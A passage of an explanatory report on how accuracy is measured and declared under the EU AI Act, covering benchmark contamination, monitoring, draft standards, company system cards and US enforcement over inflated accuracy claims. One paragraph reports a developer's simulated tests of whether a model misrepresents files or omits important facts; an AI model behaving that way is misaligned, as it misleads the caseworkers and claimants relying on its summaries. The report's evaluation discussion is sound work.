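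The benefits assistant reads the file itself, so it depends less on a user's description than a medical chatbot does. But a caseworker still has to upload the right documents and notice which parts of the summary matter.

### Leaked and overused test items

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. A model can then score well by remembering the answers. This is called contamination, and Bean, Kearns and colleagues consider it likely even when developers act in good faith.

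Developers can search their training data for test items, but the search can miss reworded copies, and outsiders rarely have the data. Benchmark authors can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files. Developers can use the string to filter those files out of training data, and a model that reproduces it was probably trained on them.

Neither method measures how much contamination raised the score. To measure that, a tester has to write new questions of the same kind. Suppose a model gets 96% on 500 old questions and 90% on 500 new ones. The difference is six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about three to nine, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the new questions might be harder, which the tester can check by giving both sets to people.

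The effect of contamination varies by benchmark and model, so no general correction exists. For GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, Bean, Kearns and colleagues cite significant drops in scores on similar new questions and think contamination has probably contributed to rising scores, but they do not quantify either. On AA-Omniscience, models' scores on public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated, so contamination had probably not changed the ranking much. But contamination that raised every model's score equally would not affect that correlation.

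Private test files can also become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose the benefits assistant's provider tries 20 versions of its prompt on the same 500 files and keeps the one that scores highest. If every version has a true accuracy of 95% and their scores vary independently, the winner will score about 96.8% on average. The real effect would be smaller, because files that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the others. The provider can avoid this inflated score by testing the chosen version once on files it has not used before. This also fits the Act's definition of testing data, which calls for an "independent evaluation".

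### Changes after the declaration

A system's accuracy can change after the provider declares it. The provider may switch to a newer model or rewrite the prompt, and a search tool may start returning different pages. The facts can change as well. Full Fact found that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, which matters when someone asks about their rights or entitlements.

The provider must assess a system again after a *substantial modification*. The Act defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the high-risk requirements) and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the intended purpose. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), EU product guidance suggests that the provider need not repeat tests of anything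 the change did not affect.

The definition is hard to apply in some cases. In one of Schnurr's examples, a supplier replaces the model inside a recruitment tool, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the original assessment anticipated it. Providers therefore have a reason to define that assessment broadly, although changes that go beyond the risks they assessed would still count as substantial modifications. The table applies the definition to the benefits assistant.

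| What happens | Likely to be a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model without having planned to, and accuracy falls below an appropriate level | Yes |
| The provider replaces the model as planned, and accuracy stays within the limits it assessed | No |
| The provider replaces the model without having planned to, and accuracy falls from 96% to 94% | Unclear |
| Benefit rates change, but the assistant does not | No, because nobody changed the system |
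| The office starts processing handwritten files | Probably not, unless this changes the intended purpose |

In the third row, the provider could argue that 94% is still appropriate, so the system still complies. But its instructions would now overstate the accuracy, and Article 13 requires them to be correct. Updating the figure would be safer, whether or not the change is substantial.

Updating one system can also make another perform worse. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set its alarms. An update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients but shifts its ratings, so the second program's alarms get worse even though nobody has changed that program. An update to a document reader could affect the benefits assistant in the same way.

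*Post-market monitoring* is meant to catch such problems. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, Article 72 requires providers to collect, document and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still complies. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and where relevant the analysis must cover interactions with other AI systems. Providers also need a written monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical file.

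Article 72 does not specify how many outputs to grade or how often. The European Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for the post-market monitoring plan by February 2026, but the July 2026 amendment replaced that requirement with guidance and a template due by 2 September 2027. The Commission is also preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

The start dates for these duties are not entirely clear. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same start dates for reporting serious incidents as for declaring accuracy. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists monitoring and incident reporting as applicable to some Annex I products since 2 August 2026.

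### Human review

A caseworker who checks each summary may catch its errors, so the office's final error rate could be lower than the assistant's. But caseworkers can also miss errors or replace something correct with something wrong. If the assistant's error rate is e, reviewers catch and correct a share d of the errors, and they spoil a share f of the correct summaries, then:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

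If 5% of summaries are wrong, and caseworkers correct 60% of those but introduce errors into 1% of the others, the final error rate is about 3%. If they come to trust the assistant and correct only 20% of the wrong summaries, the rate is about 5%, almost the same as without review.

There is evidence both that users can work around a system's mistakes and that they can miss them. In the medical self-assessment trial, some participants steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes, and one deliberately withheld information to test its suggestions. Others seem to have trusted it too readily, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, a comment article for Press Gazette (Reeves, 2026), reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

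Professionals can also fail to benefit from good output. Bean, Payne and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. In another, doctors with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and the model alone did better than either group.

None of these people were caseworkers checking summaries, so the results do not provide values for d or f. They do suggest that a provider should measure both values before claiming that human review makes its system safe. The provider should also measure them separately for omissions, because a caseworker can check a date against one letter but may have to read the whole file to discover that the summary left out a child.

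A more accurate assistant could even lead to worse results. Suppose an update reduces its error rate from 5% to 3%, but caseworkers then check less carefully and correct only 20% of errors instead of 60%. The error rate after their corrections rises from 2% to 2.4%, not counting any correct summaries they make wrong.

### What better testing can fix

Providers can close much of the gap between test and use, and can start by sampling the cases they expect customers to have. Bean, Kearns and colleagues recommend random sampling or stratified sampling, which draws separately from each important group. They note that a small, well-chosen test can be more valid than a large one.

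Suppose the provider tests 250 typed and 250 handwritten files and gets 96% and 84%. An office where 80% of files are handwritten can then calculate its own expected accuracy:

0.2 × 96% + 0.8 × 84% = 86.4%

This is more useful to the office than the overall 90%. Grading all 500 summaries at ten minutes each would take about 83 hours, and the figure for handwritten files would still have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Each further group needs more files. The calculation also assumes that the office's handwritten files are about as hard as the provider's, and it can't account for differences that nobody thought to sample, such as files in another language.

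Private test sets reduce contamination, but someone has to write, protect and eventually replace them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty items like those OpenAI found in two public coding benchmarks. And a private test can be just as unlike real work as a public one.

To learn how people will use the system, the provider has to test it with people. Bean, Payne and colleagues recommend doing this before any public release in healthcare. Such testing is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark, but simulated users were a poor substitute in their trial. It also adds some legal work. Schnurr notes that the Act exempts testing before sale from its rules, but not testing in real-world conditions, which has a separate regulated procedure for high-risk systems.

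Continued measurement can detect changes that no test before sale could. If the office grades a random sample of the assistant's summaries each month, the amount of grading needed depends on how quickly it wants to notice a problem, such as a fall in accuracy from 96% to 90%.

| Summaries graded each month | Time at ten minutes each | Errors that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 96% | Chance of an alarm at 90% |
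|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 hours | 5 or more | 5% | 57% |
| 200 | 33 hours | 14 or more | 3% | 94% |

With the smaller sample, the office could easily need two or three months to notice that errors had more than doubled. By then, caseworkers would have decided many claims with the worse version.

The office needs someone to compare a random sample of summaries with the complete files, including summaries that the caseworker accepted without changes. Counting the corrections that caseworkers already make would take less work, but it would record only the errors they notice. If caseworkers came to trust the assistant more, they would make fewer corrections, and the assistant would appear to improve even if it had not.

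## What do the draft standards require?

The AI Act does not expressly require a provider to test its system on handwritten files or with real caseworkers, or to report confidence intervals. Whether providers do these things will depend largely on technical standards, which European and international organisations are still writing.

### How a standard creates a presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission requests in support of a law. The European Commission explained the process in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For the AI Act, it works roughly as follows:

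1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and Cenelec. It sent one in 2023 and replaced it in 2025.
2. Experts on the two organisations' joint committee, JTC 21, write a draft. Commission officials attend the meetings and review drafts, but do not write them.
3. National standards bodies collect comments on the draft and vote on it. This stage is the enquiry.
4. The Commission assesses whether the finished standard fits the Act and the request.
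5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. An annex to the standard matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

From then on, authorities must presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

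Providers can show compliance without following harmonised standards. But the presumption of conformity that comes with following them is valuable, because an authority that doubts a system's accuracy then has to show what is wrong with it. The presumption is only as demanding as the standard. If a standard only told providers to choose a metric and report the result, and its annex listed Article 15 as covered, a provider could gain the presumption for a system that few people would call accurate. The Commission's assessment is supposed to prevent this.

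No accuracy standard has this effect yet, because all the relevant ones are still in preparation.

| Document | What it covers | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy of AI systems in general | Project began in August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC DIS 23282 | Evaluating language systems | Enquiry closed on 4 November 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision systems | Enquiry began in March 2026, with publication planned for March 2027 |
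| ISO/IEC 4213 | Measuring classification, regression, clustering and recommendation | New version still under development in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Testing systems that answer text prompts with text | Approved project in June 2026 |

"prEN" marks a draft European standard, and "DIS" marks a draft international one. CEN and Cenelec can adopt standards from ISO and IEC, their international counterparts. A "TS" is a technical specification, which is less formal than a full standard.

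### Accuracy now has its own project

Until early 2026, JTC 21 planned to cover accuracy and robustness (how well a system copes with errors and unexpected conditions) in one document, prEN 18229-2. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the working group dealt with the last requests for changes in late January and was about to send the text to the Commission before the enquiry.

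JTC 21 then divided the series differently. By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency and listed no part on accuracy. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a record kept by the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August as the starting date for both the accuracy project and a separate part on robustness.

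| Part of prEN 18229 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging |
| 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency |
| 3 | None | Human oversight |
| 4 | None | Accuracy |
| 5 | None | Robustness |

JTC 21 split accuracy off, but the public records don't include a reason. One likely explanation is that the Commission's request lists these five subjects separately, and each now has its own part. Separate parts can also progress at different speeds. Logging went to enquiry in May and human oversight in August, while accuracy had only just restarted.

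The change has left some confusing references. DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary that describes transparency. Anyone who orders DIN's draft edition, dated January 2027, for the accuracy rules will probably receive a text about something else. The computer vision draft also cites Part 2 for robustness.

Part 4 matters most for declared accuracy. The Commission asked for standards that require providers to select and declare metrics and levels, and Part 4 is the natural place for that rule, although the transparency part may also deal with the instructions for use. DIN lists no draft of Part 4 yet. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says Part 4 will provide "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" that are not specific to any sector. An older scope for the combined document, listed in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025)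 from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), included a method for adapting the general requirements to particular fields and applications. Part 4's scope does not mention such a method, so Part 4 seems unlikely to contain figures for benefits decisions or medical summaries.

The project is late. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows that the deadline for CEN and Cenelec to adopt the standards moved from April 2025 to August 2026, the month Part 4 began. The accuracy duty starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. By then, JTC 21 would have to finish a draft, hold an enquiry, deal with the comments and publish the standard, and the Commission would have to assess and cite it.

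This schedule is tight but possible, especially if the experts reuse the accuracy text from the combined draft. The quality management standard, EN 18286, failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, yet Portail Qualité listed it as published in July. If Part 4 is not ready in time, providers will still have to declare accuracy, but they will have no harmonised accuracy standard to follow.

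### What the computer vision draft requires

According to CEN, no single metric suits all of computer vision, because the right one depends on the task and on what counts as success. Its draft, prEN 18281, divides evaluation into three categories.

| Category | Examples of tasks | What the tester compares |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth-based | Detecting objects, outlining them, estimating a pose | Each output with a labelled correct answer |
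| Generative | Creating images, changing their style, filling in missing areas | Generated images as a group with real images as a group |
| Semantic | Describing an image, answering questions about it | The meaning of the output with the meaning of a reference |

The draft states that for generative tasks "no unique ground truth can be defined". CEN describes successful generation as producing realistic and diverse content, which leaves out whether a picture shows what the user asked for. Only about one of the draft's 56 pages gives guidance on image generation, while more than ten cover image analysis.

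The semantic category comes closest to covering systems that write text. CEN recognizes that more than one output may be acceptable, and wants evaluation to account for differences in wording, relevance to the context and "factual consistency". However, none of the roughly 40 metrics in the draft's contents list measures whether statements are true, and the chapter on individual tasks has no heading for describing images or answering questions about them. CEN expects testers to use the draft together with the language standard when a system handles both images and text.

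In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Much of the draft consists of definitions and formulas, and its general requirements mostly concern calculation. Testers must make every numerical result reproducible and prevent errors such as division by zero. In a note, CEN also says that they must state the number of bins if they report the expected calibration error, but notes in standards do not normally create requirements.

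If some classes are much rarer than others, the draft requires testers to use macro-averaging, balanced accuracy, "weighted variants" or another established correction. This could prevent a seriously misleading declaration. The draft would cover the melanoma detector described earlier, because it is a computer vision system. The table compares the detector with the program that answers "no melanoma" to everybody.

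| Metric | Working detector | Program that never finds melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of people with and without melanoma classified correctly) | 87% | 50% |
| Macro-averaged F1 (the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores) | 62% | 50% |
| Weighted F1 (the same average, weighted by class size) | 99.4% | 99.7% |

Balanced accuracy and macro-averaged F1 both rank the useless program below the detector. Weighted F1 ranks it first again, because people without melanoma make up 99.8% of the weight. The rule does not specify the weights, so a provider could cite the words "weighted variants" to justify using weighted F1, though an auditor could argue that this weighting does not correct the imbalance and so defeats the rule's purpose. Even without weighted F1, the provider could declare either 87% or 62% for the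 same detector.

CEN is more cautious about these figures, describing them as measurements at one point in time under defined test conditions that "do not, on their own, guarantee stable performance" across all the conditions in which people use a system. The draft recommends but does not require that test data be statistically representative of real operating conditions, although JTC 21 is preparing another standard, prEN 18284, with requirements for datasets. A benefits office with mostly handwritten files would depend more on prEN 18284 than on any formula in this draft.

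### What the language draft covers

ISO/IEC DIS 23282 is the draft most relevant to the benefits assistant. According to SFS's *ISO/IEC DIS 23282* (2026), a notice from the Finnish standards body, the draft is meant to define methods for measuring the quality of a language system's results and to give guidance on selecting and interpreting them. The notice also mentions requirements for how testers implement the metrics and for the technical resources they use.

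The full text is for sale, but the contents list is public. Under the heading for sequence generation, which includes producing text, CEN lists BLEU, several versions of ROUGE, word and character error rates, BERTScore, COMET and perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and the other metrics compare the output with a reference, but none of them measures whether a statement is true.

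The draft also has a chapter on human evaluation. Four protocols in it have their own headings. Three are listening tests for speech or other audio, and the fourth averages individual ratings. Another section, about two pages long, covers quality and error criteria. Later headings cover question answering, summarisation, translation, writing code and systems with several components.

A contents list does not show whether a metric is compulsory, recommended or only described. The draft may include a long explanation of why ROUGE is a poor measure of truth. The error criteria may include false statements and omissions, and the section on summarisation may include an instruction to check each claim against the source document. But that section is only about a page long, which leaves little room for a detailed method.

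No heading mentions factuality, groundedness, hallucination, abstention or calibration. The nearest is "claim and fact extraction", but it is listed as a task that a language system might perform, such as finding the claims in a news article, and not as a way to evaluate generated text. The draft may therefore omit the methods that researchers use to split a text into claims and check them, or cover them under a broader heading.

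Leaving abstention out of a standard would matter in practice. If the benefits assistant leaves a date blank because the scan is illegible, its provider has to decide whether to count that as an error, a success or neither. Each choice produces a different accuracy figure, and a standard could specify which one to use in a single sentence.

According to DIN, Germany's consultation on the draft ran from 4 September to 4 November 2026. Finland's consultation closed the same day, and the text may still change in response to comments.

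### Classification and prompt-based systems

The benefits assistant also recommends a decision, "grant" or "refuse", and this part of its output fits ISO/IEC 4213 better. The 2022 version is a technical specification that covers only classification. The new version will add regression (predicting numbers), clustering (grouping similar items) and recommendation. prEN 18281 already refers to clauses of the new version for its definitions of accuracy, precision, recall and F1, although that version was still unfinished when Luxembourg published its list in July.

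A provider may therefore need one standard for the recommendation and another for the summary. Combining the results is harder. If an assistant recommends the right decision in 95% of cases and writes a fully supported summary in 90%, it would get both right in anywhere from 85% to 90% of cases, depending on how often the errors coincide. The language draft's short chapter on systems with several components may help.

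ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 is the only one of the five projects specifically about generative systems that answer prompts. ISO lists it as an approved project. The original proposal, which the British standards body BSI reproduces in *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, names hallucination as a new risk and notes that generative output is "less bounded and predictable" than that of other AI. One of its main methods is red teaming, in which people or models deliberately try to make a system fail. Red teaming helps find kinds of error that nobody anticipated, but it does not give an accuracy level, because the prompts are chosen for difficulty and do not represent ordinary use.

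The proposal is for a "qualitative, objective-driven specification", which would list the concerns testers should address but would not set quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. A provider could presumably follow it using 50 prompts or 5,000, although 50 successes in a row would still be compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. The project is also international and not a harmonised European standard, so following it would not by itself create a presumption of conformity.

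### What the provider still decides

The drafts leave the choice of metric mostly to the provider. The computer vision draft matches metrics to tasks and offers guidance, but it often lists several metrics for the same task. The language draft seems to do the same.

The provider also chooses the threshold. CEN's computer vision draft includes typical ranges of values for its metrics, but only to help readers interpret results, and a typical score is not necessarily good enough for a particular use. ETUC describes JTC 21's draft on risk management, prEN 18228, as setting out methods for deciding whether a provider's measures achieve an acceptable level of risk, which might narrow the provider's choice of threshold. The provider would still apply those methods itself, at least at first.

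The weighting of errors can matter even more. If every error counts the same, the program that never finds melanoma beats the working detector, because it makes 20 errors, all missed cancers, while the detector makes 90 (5 missed cancers and 85 false alarms). The detector scores better only if a missed cancer counts more than about 5.7 times as much as a false alarm. CEN wants the weighting of metrics to reflect the context of use and "the potential consequences of error", but gives no weights.

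The language draft does list a metric that makes such weights explicit, the detection cost function, which multiplies the rates of misses and false alarms by weights the tester chooses. But the contents list places it under identification tasks, which are much easier to score than free text. For a summary, someone would first have to decide how many times worse it is to leave out a dependent child than to get a date wrong.

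### Shared benchmarks

Shared benchmarks could take some of these decisions away from providers. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage these benchmarks "as appropriate", in cooperation with organisations such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. It sets no deadline and does not oblige providers to use the results. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues still could not tell whether anyone was developing such benchmarks.

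The draft standards can't replace a benchmark, because they define metrics and describe what test data should be like but don't include test cases. A benchmark for benefits assistants could consist of several hundred invented files, each with an expert's list of the facts that a summary must include. Offices could then compare products using the same cases and the same definition of an error. Benefit rules differ between countries and change every year, so someone would have to maintain many versions. They would also have to keep some of the files secret so that products aren't trained on them.

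### The case for procedural standards

There are good reasons to standardise how providers measure accuracy without setting the score they must reach. One error in twenty statements may be acceptable in a first overview but dangerous in a list of drug doses. No committee could set sensible minimums for every use of a language model, and fixed tests go out of date quickly, as happened with the coding benchmarks that OpenAI abandoned.

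Common procedures would still be an improvement. According to the proposal for ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, today's methods are fragmented and inconsistent, and a standard should make results more comparable and reproducible. If two providers had to split summaries into statements in the same way, an office could at least compare their figures, and an auditor could repeat the calculation to check whether the provider had followed the rules.

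A provider can follow a procedure faithfully and still choose a metric that makes its system look good. The Act requires the provider to justify its metrics in the technical file, but deployers do not normally see that file. Part 4 could require the same justification in the instructions for use, along with the number of test cases and the definition of an error. Providers would still be free to choose their metrics, but deployers would be able to see those choices.

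### Who writes the standards

Leaving such choices to standards committees gives their members considerable influence. In 2023 Shrishak reported that ICCL and other civil society groups doubted whether standards bodies had the expertise or the incentive to protect the public interest and fundamental rights. In its request, the Commission asked that the public interest have a prominent role, but Shrishak thought it unclear how the Commission would check this when some participants' business models might conflict with the public interest.

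Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, took a similar complaint to the European Ombudsman in 2025. It described AI standard-setting as "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. It bases its legal argument on *James Elliott Construction* (2016), in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. The group argues that if standards have legal effects, the public should know who writes them.

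The Commission replied that drafting standards is a private activity based on consensus, and that it may not interfere with the technical content as long as the standards follow the law. It pointed to its own supervision, noting that seven of its officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, that about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and that CEN and Cenelec must report every six months on how they involve small companies and civil society.

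This only partly answers the complaint. Officials can check whether a draft complies with the Act, but they leave technical decisions, such as the choice between two lawful metrics, to the committee. The Commission was also poorly placed to dispute the claim about large companies, because it had told the group in August 2025 that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The European Ombudsman welcomed the Commission's detailed response but concluded that "important issues remain to be addressed".

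National standards bodies vote on the drafts, and too few of them supported the quality management draft for it to pass. This is some evidence that a few companies can't push through whatever they like. But a vote comes late, after the experts have settled most of the details.

Pressure to finish quickly may make participation harder. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to have a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 complete six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups received them for final comments. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this an exceptional decision that balanced speed with inclusiveness.

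Outsiders also have trouble reading the texts. Drafts are confidential while the committee works on them, according to ETUC. Once the enquiry begins, access depends on the country. The German edition of the language draft costs from €229.30, while people in Finland can register on a website to read drafts and comment. An organisation that represents benefit claimants would have most influence over Part 4 now, while the experts are still writing it. But it would have to take part in the committee's work to see the text, usually through a national standards body.

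## What happened when published accuracy claims were checked?

Companies were publishing accuracy figures before anyone began writing a European standard for them. US authorities and university researchers have checked a few of these figures, and how much they could establish depended largely on what the company had claimed.

### What AI companies publish now

The closest thing to an accuracy declaration for a leading model is its system card, where the developer describes the tests it ran before release. Developers largely choose which accuracy figures to include.

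Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports one test of factual knowledge. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on the public questions of AA-Omniscience without web search and got a net score of 0.57, or 57 on Artificial Analysis's scale. Anthropic describes this as slightly below Mythos 5's score, although "within error bars", but the text does not give their size.

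The net score is the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered incorrectly, so it does not show the error rate. A model that got 57% right and declined the rest would score 0.57, and so would one that got 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. Anthropic also charts correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and explains that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more wrong answers.

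An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, came first on the net score but 15th on the hallucination rate, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

Another of Anthropic's tests is more relevant to a product like the benefits assistant. AI investigators put Mythos 5.1 through about 4,100 simulated investigations and scored its behaviour out of 10. Among other things, they checked whether it misrepresented files or omitted facts that the user would clearly find important. Anthropic shows 95% confidence intervals for these scores. But the scores reflect "rate or severity", so a benefits office could not use them to estimate how many summaries would leave out a dependent child.

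For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users of its earlier models had reported a factual error. It measured how often Astra made any error and how often Astra repeated the one the user had reported. OpenAI writes that Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives the figures only in a chart.

OpenAI warns that these error rates don't represent ordinary use, because it chose conversations where errors were especially likely. This choice may also favour the new model. Conversations that earlier models got wrong overrepresent those models' weak spots, so a new model could do better on them even if it had just as many weak spots elsewhere. Similarly, OpenAI says it expected older models to do worse on its tests of harmful prompts, because the prompts were designed to defeat those models. Users can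 also report only the errors they notice.

An earlier OpenAI test came closer to estimating accuracy in ordinary use. The news site AIgazine reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. About 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card contains only the test on reported errors.

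Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reported scores of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified and 70.5% on the FACTS suite, without confidence intervals. When the public FACTS leaderboard opened the following month, it listed the model at 68.8%.

### Comparing companies' figures

These results cannot show which company's model is most accurate. Anthropic's 0.57 is a balance of right and wrong answers to short questions, OpenAI's rates describe conversations that had already gone wrong once, and Google's percentages come from two other benchmarks.

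Anthropic and OpenAI do both report results on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations that physicians wrote marking criteria for. Even there, a fair comparison would require the same grader and the same treatment of long answers. OpenAI notes that longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so it deducts points for length. On the original HealthBench, this reverses the order of two of its own models:

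| | Average length (characters) | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

The version of the benchmark matters even more. GPT-6 Astra's adjusted score for answering medical questions is 36.6 on HealthBench Hard, 64.7 on HealthBench Professional and 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus.

Tests also change between cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, included a test of whether the model rejects questions based on a false premise. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, the model rejected them 80.0% of the time, but this result was not comparable with those in earlier cards because Anthropic had made the test harder. The September card has no section on that test.

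Published figures can also be wrong. OpenAI released the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026. On 22 September it revised the model's HealthBench results because it had run the tests with the wrong configuration, and it recorded the change openly. A provider that found such a mistake in its instructions for use would have to get the correction to every deployer.

By November both companies had newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's new card six days earlier. The September figures had applied to the companies' latest models for less than three months.

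### Pieces Technologies: one severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, quotes the company's marketing promise that the product "summarizes, charts, and drafts clinical notes" so that staff don't have to.

Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The two limits are equal, and it is unclear from the names how a "critical" hallucination differs from a "severe" one.

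The rates also have no stated denominator. Suppose a hospital produces 200,000 summaries a year, each with 20 statements. It could expect up to two severe errors a year if the rate is per summary, and up to 40 if it is per statement.

The Texas attorney general investigated whether these claims broke the state's law against deceptive trade practices. He concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety, but he did not publish an error rate of his own. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time, according to his office's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024).

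Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal, a health privacy news site, that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate". The two sides settled without any payment from Pieces. The state asked a district court to approve the agreement in late August 2024, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024).

Nobody therefore publicly established whether the advertised rate was true. Supporting a rate that low would have required about 300,000 error-free cases. The attorney general would also have needed access to patient records, and clinicians to decide which errors were severe.

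The settlement instead requires Pieces to explain any metric it advertises for a generative AI product. It must disclose "the meaning or definition of such metric" (quoted by the law firm Troutman Pepper, 2024) and how it calculated the result. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor, according to Fox in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations and about misuses that could make inaccurate output more likely. The agreement lasts five years, but the state can end it after one if Pieces asks.

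Disclosing the definition and calculation would let a hospital see whether the rate was per summary or per statement, and repeat the calculation on its own records. The auditor option gives a hospital more assurance that the figure was checked, but the hospital could know less about what the figure means. On this point the settlement is more specific than Article 13 of the AI Act.

### Workado: 98% or 53%

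Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI system had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate across many kinds of text and several AI systems. In April 2025 the FTC announced a complaint alleging that the claim was false, misleading or unsupported by evidence. An FTC official said the tool "did no better than a coin toss". In independent testing, it had been 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

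The gap probably came from the training data. Workado had told customers that it used blog posts and Wikipedia entries, among other material. According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025), the FTC alleged that the company had trained the tool only on academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy. A benefits assistant tested on typed files and used on handwritten ones has the same problem, but Workado's claim explicitly covered the untested material.

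The claim was easy to test because the product gives one of two answers and a tester can know the right one in advance. The tester collects some texts written by people, generates others with a chatbot, and counts how many the tool sorts correctly, without having to judge whether an answer is partly right. The claim was also so far from the truth that a small test would have been enough. If the tool were 98% accurate, the chance of it getting nine or more of 20 texts wrong would be far below one in a million.

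However, the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes the 53% as accuracy on "non-academic AI-generated text". If the test contained only AI-written text, 53% is the tool's recall and doesn't measure how often it labels human writing as AI-written. Comparing the 53% with a coin toss would then be misleading, because a tool that called every text AI-written would score 100%.

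This ambiguity would not have justified Workado's claim. Even if the tool recognised every human text correctly, its overall accuracy would be only 76.5% in a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts. It could reach 98% only if fewer than about one text in 23 were AI-written, and customers would hardly understand the claim that way.

The FTC approved the final order, dated 21 August 2025, by three votes to none. Workado may not make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must keep that evidence and post a description of it on its website within a day of making such a claim. It must also email eligible customers about the settlement and report on its compliance. The order covers tools that detect AI-generated text, images and video. It lasts 20 years, with some exceptions, and each violation could cost the company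 up to $53,088.

The FTC did not have to prove that the tool was inaccurate, because US law requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. This rule also helps with open-ended output. The FTC also acted against DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer, and alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. The FTC did not need a method for scoring legal documents to make that case.

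The rule requires a claim that evidence could support or disprove. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, treats Workado's figure as an express, falsifiable claim to which ordinary deception law applies. He contrasts such claims with requests that have no single best output, such as advice about a marriage. For generative systems, he would limit enforcement to what someone can verify, such as whether the system consulted the sources it identified or followed a stated constraint. This test would cover a claim that every statement in a summary appears in the file, but not a claim that the summary is "excellent."

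### Legal research tools: "hallucination-free"

Researchers have thoroughly tested legal research tools, which produce open-ended text. The tools search a database of cases and statutes and pass the results to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and Thomson Reuters said its tools avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

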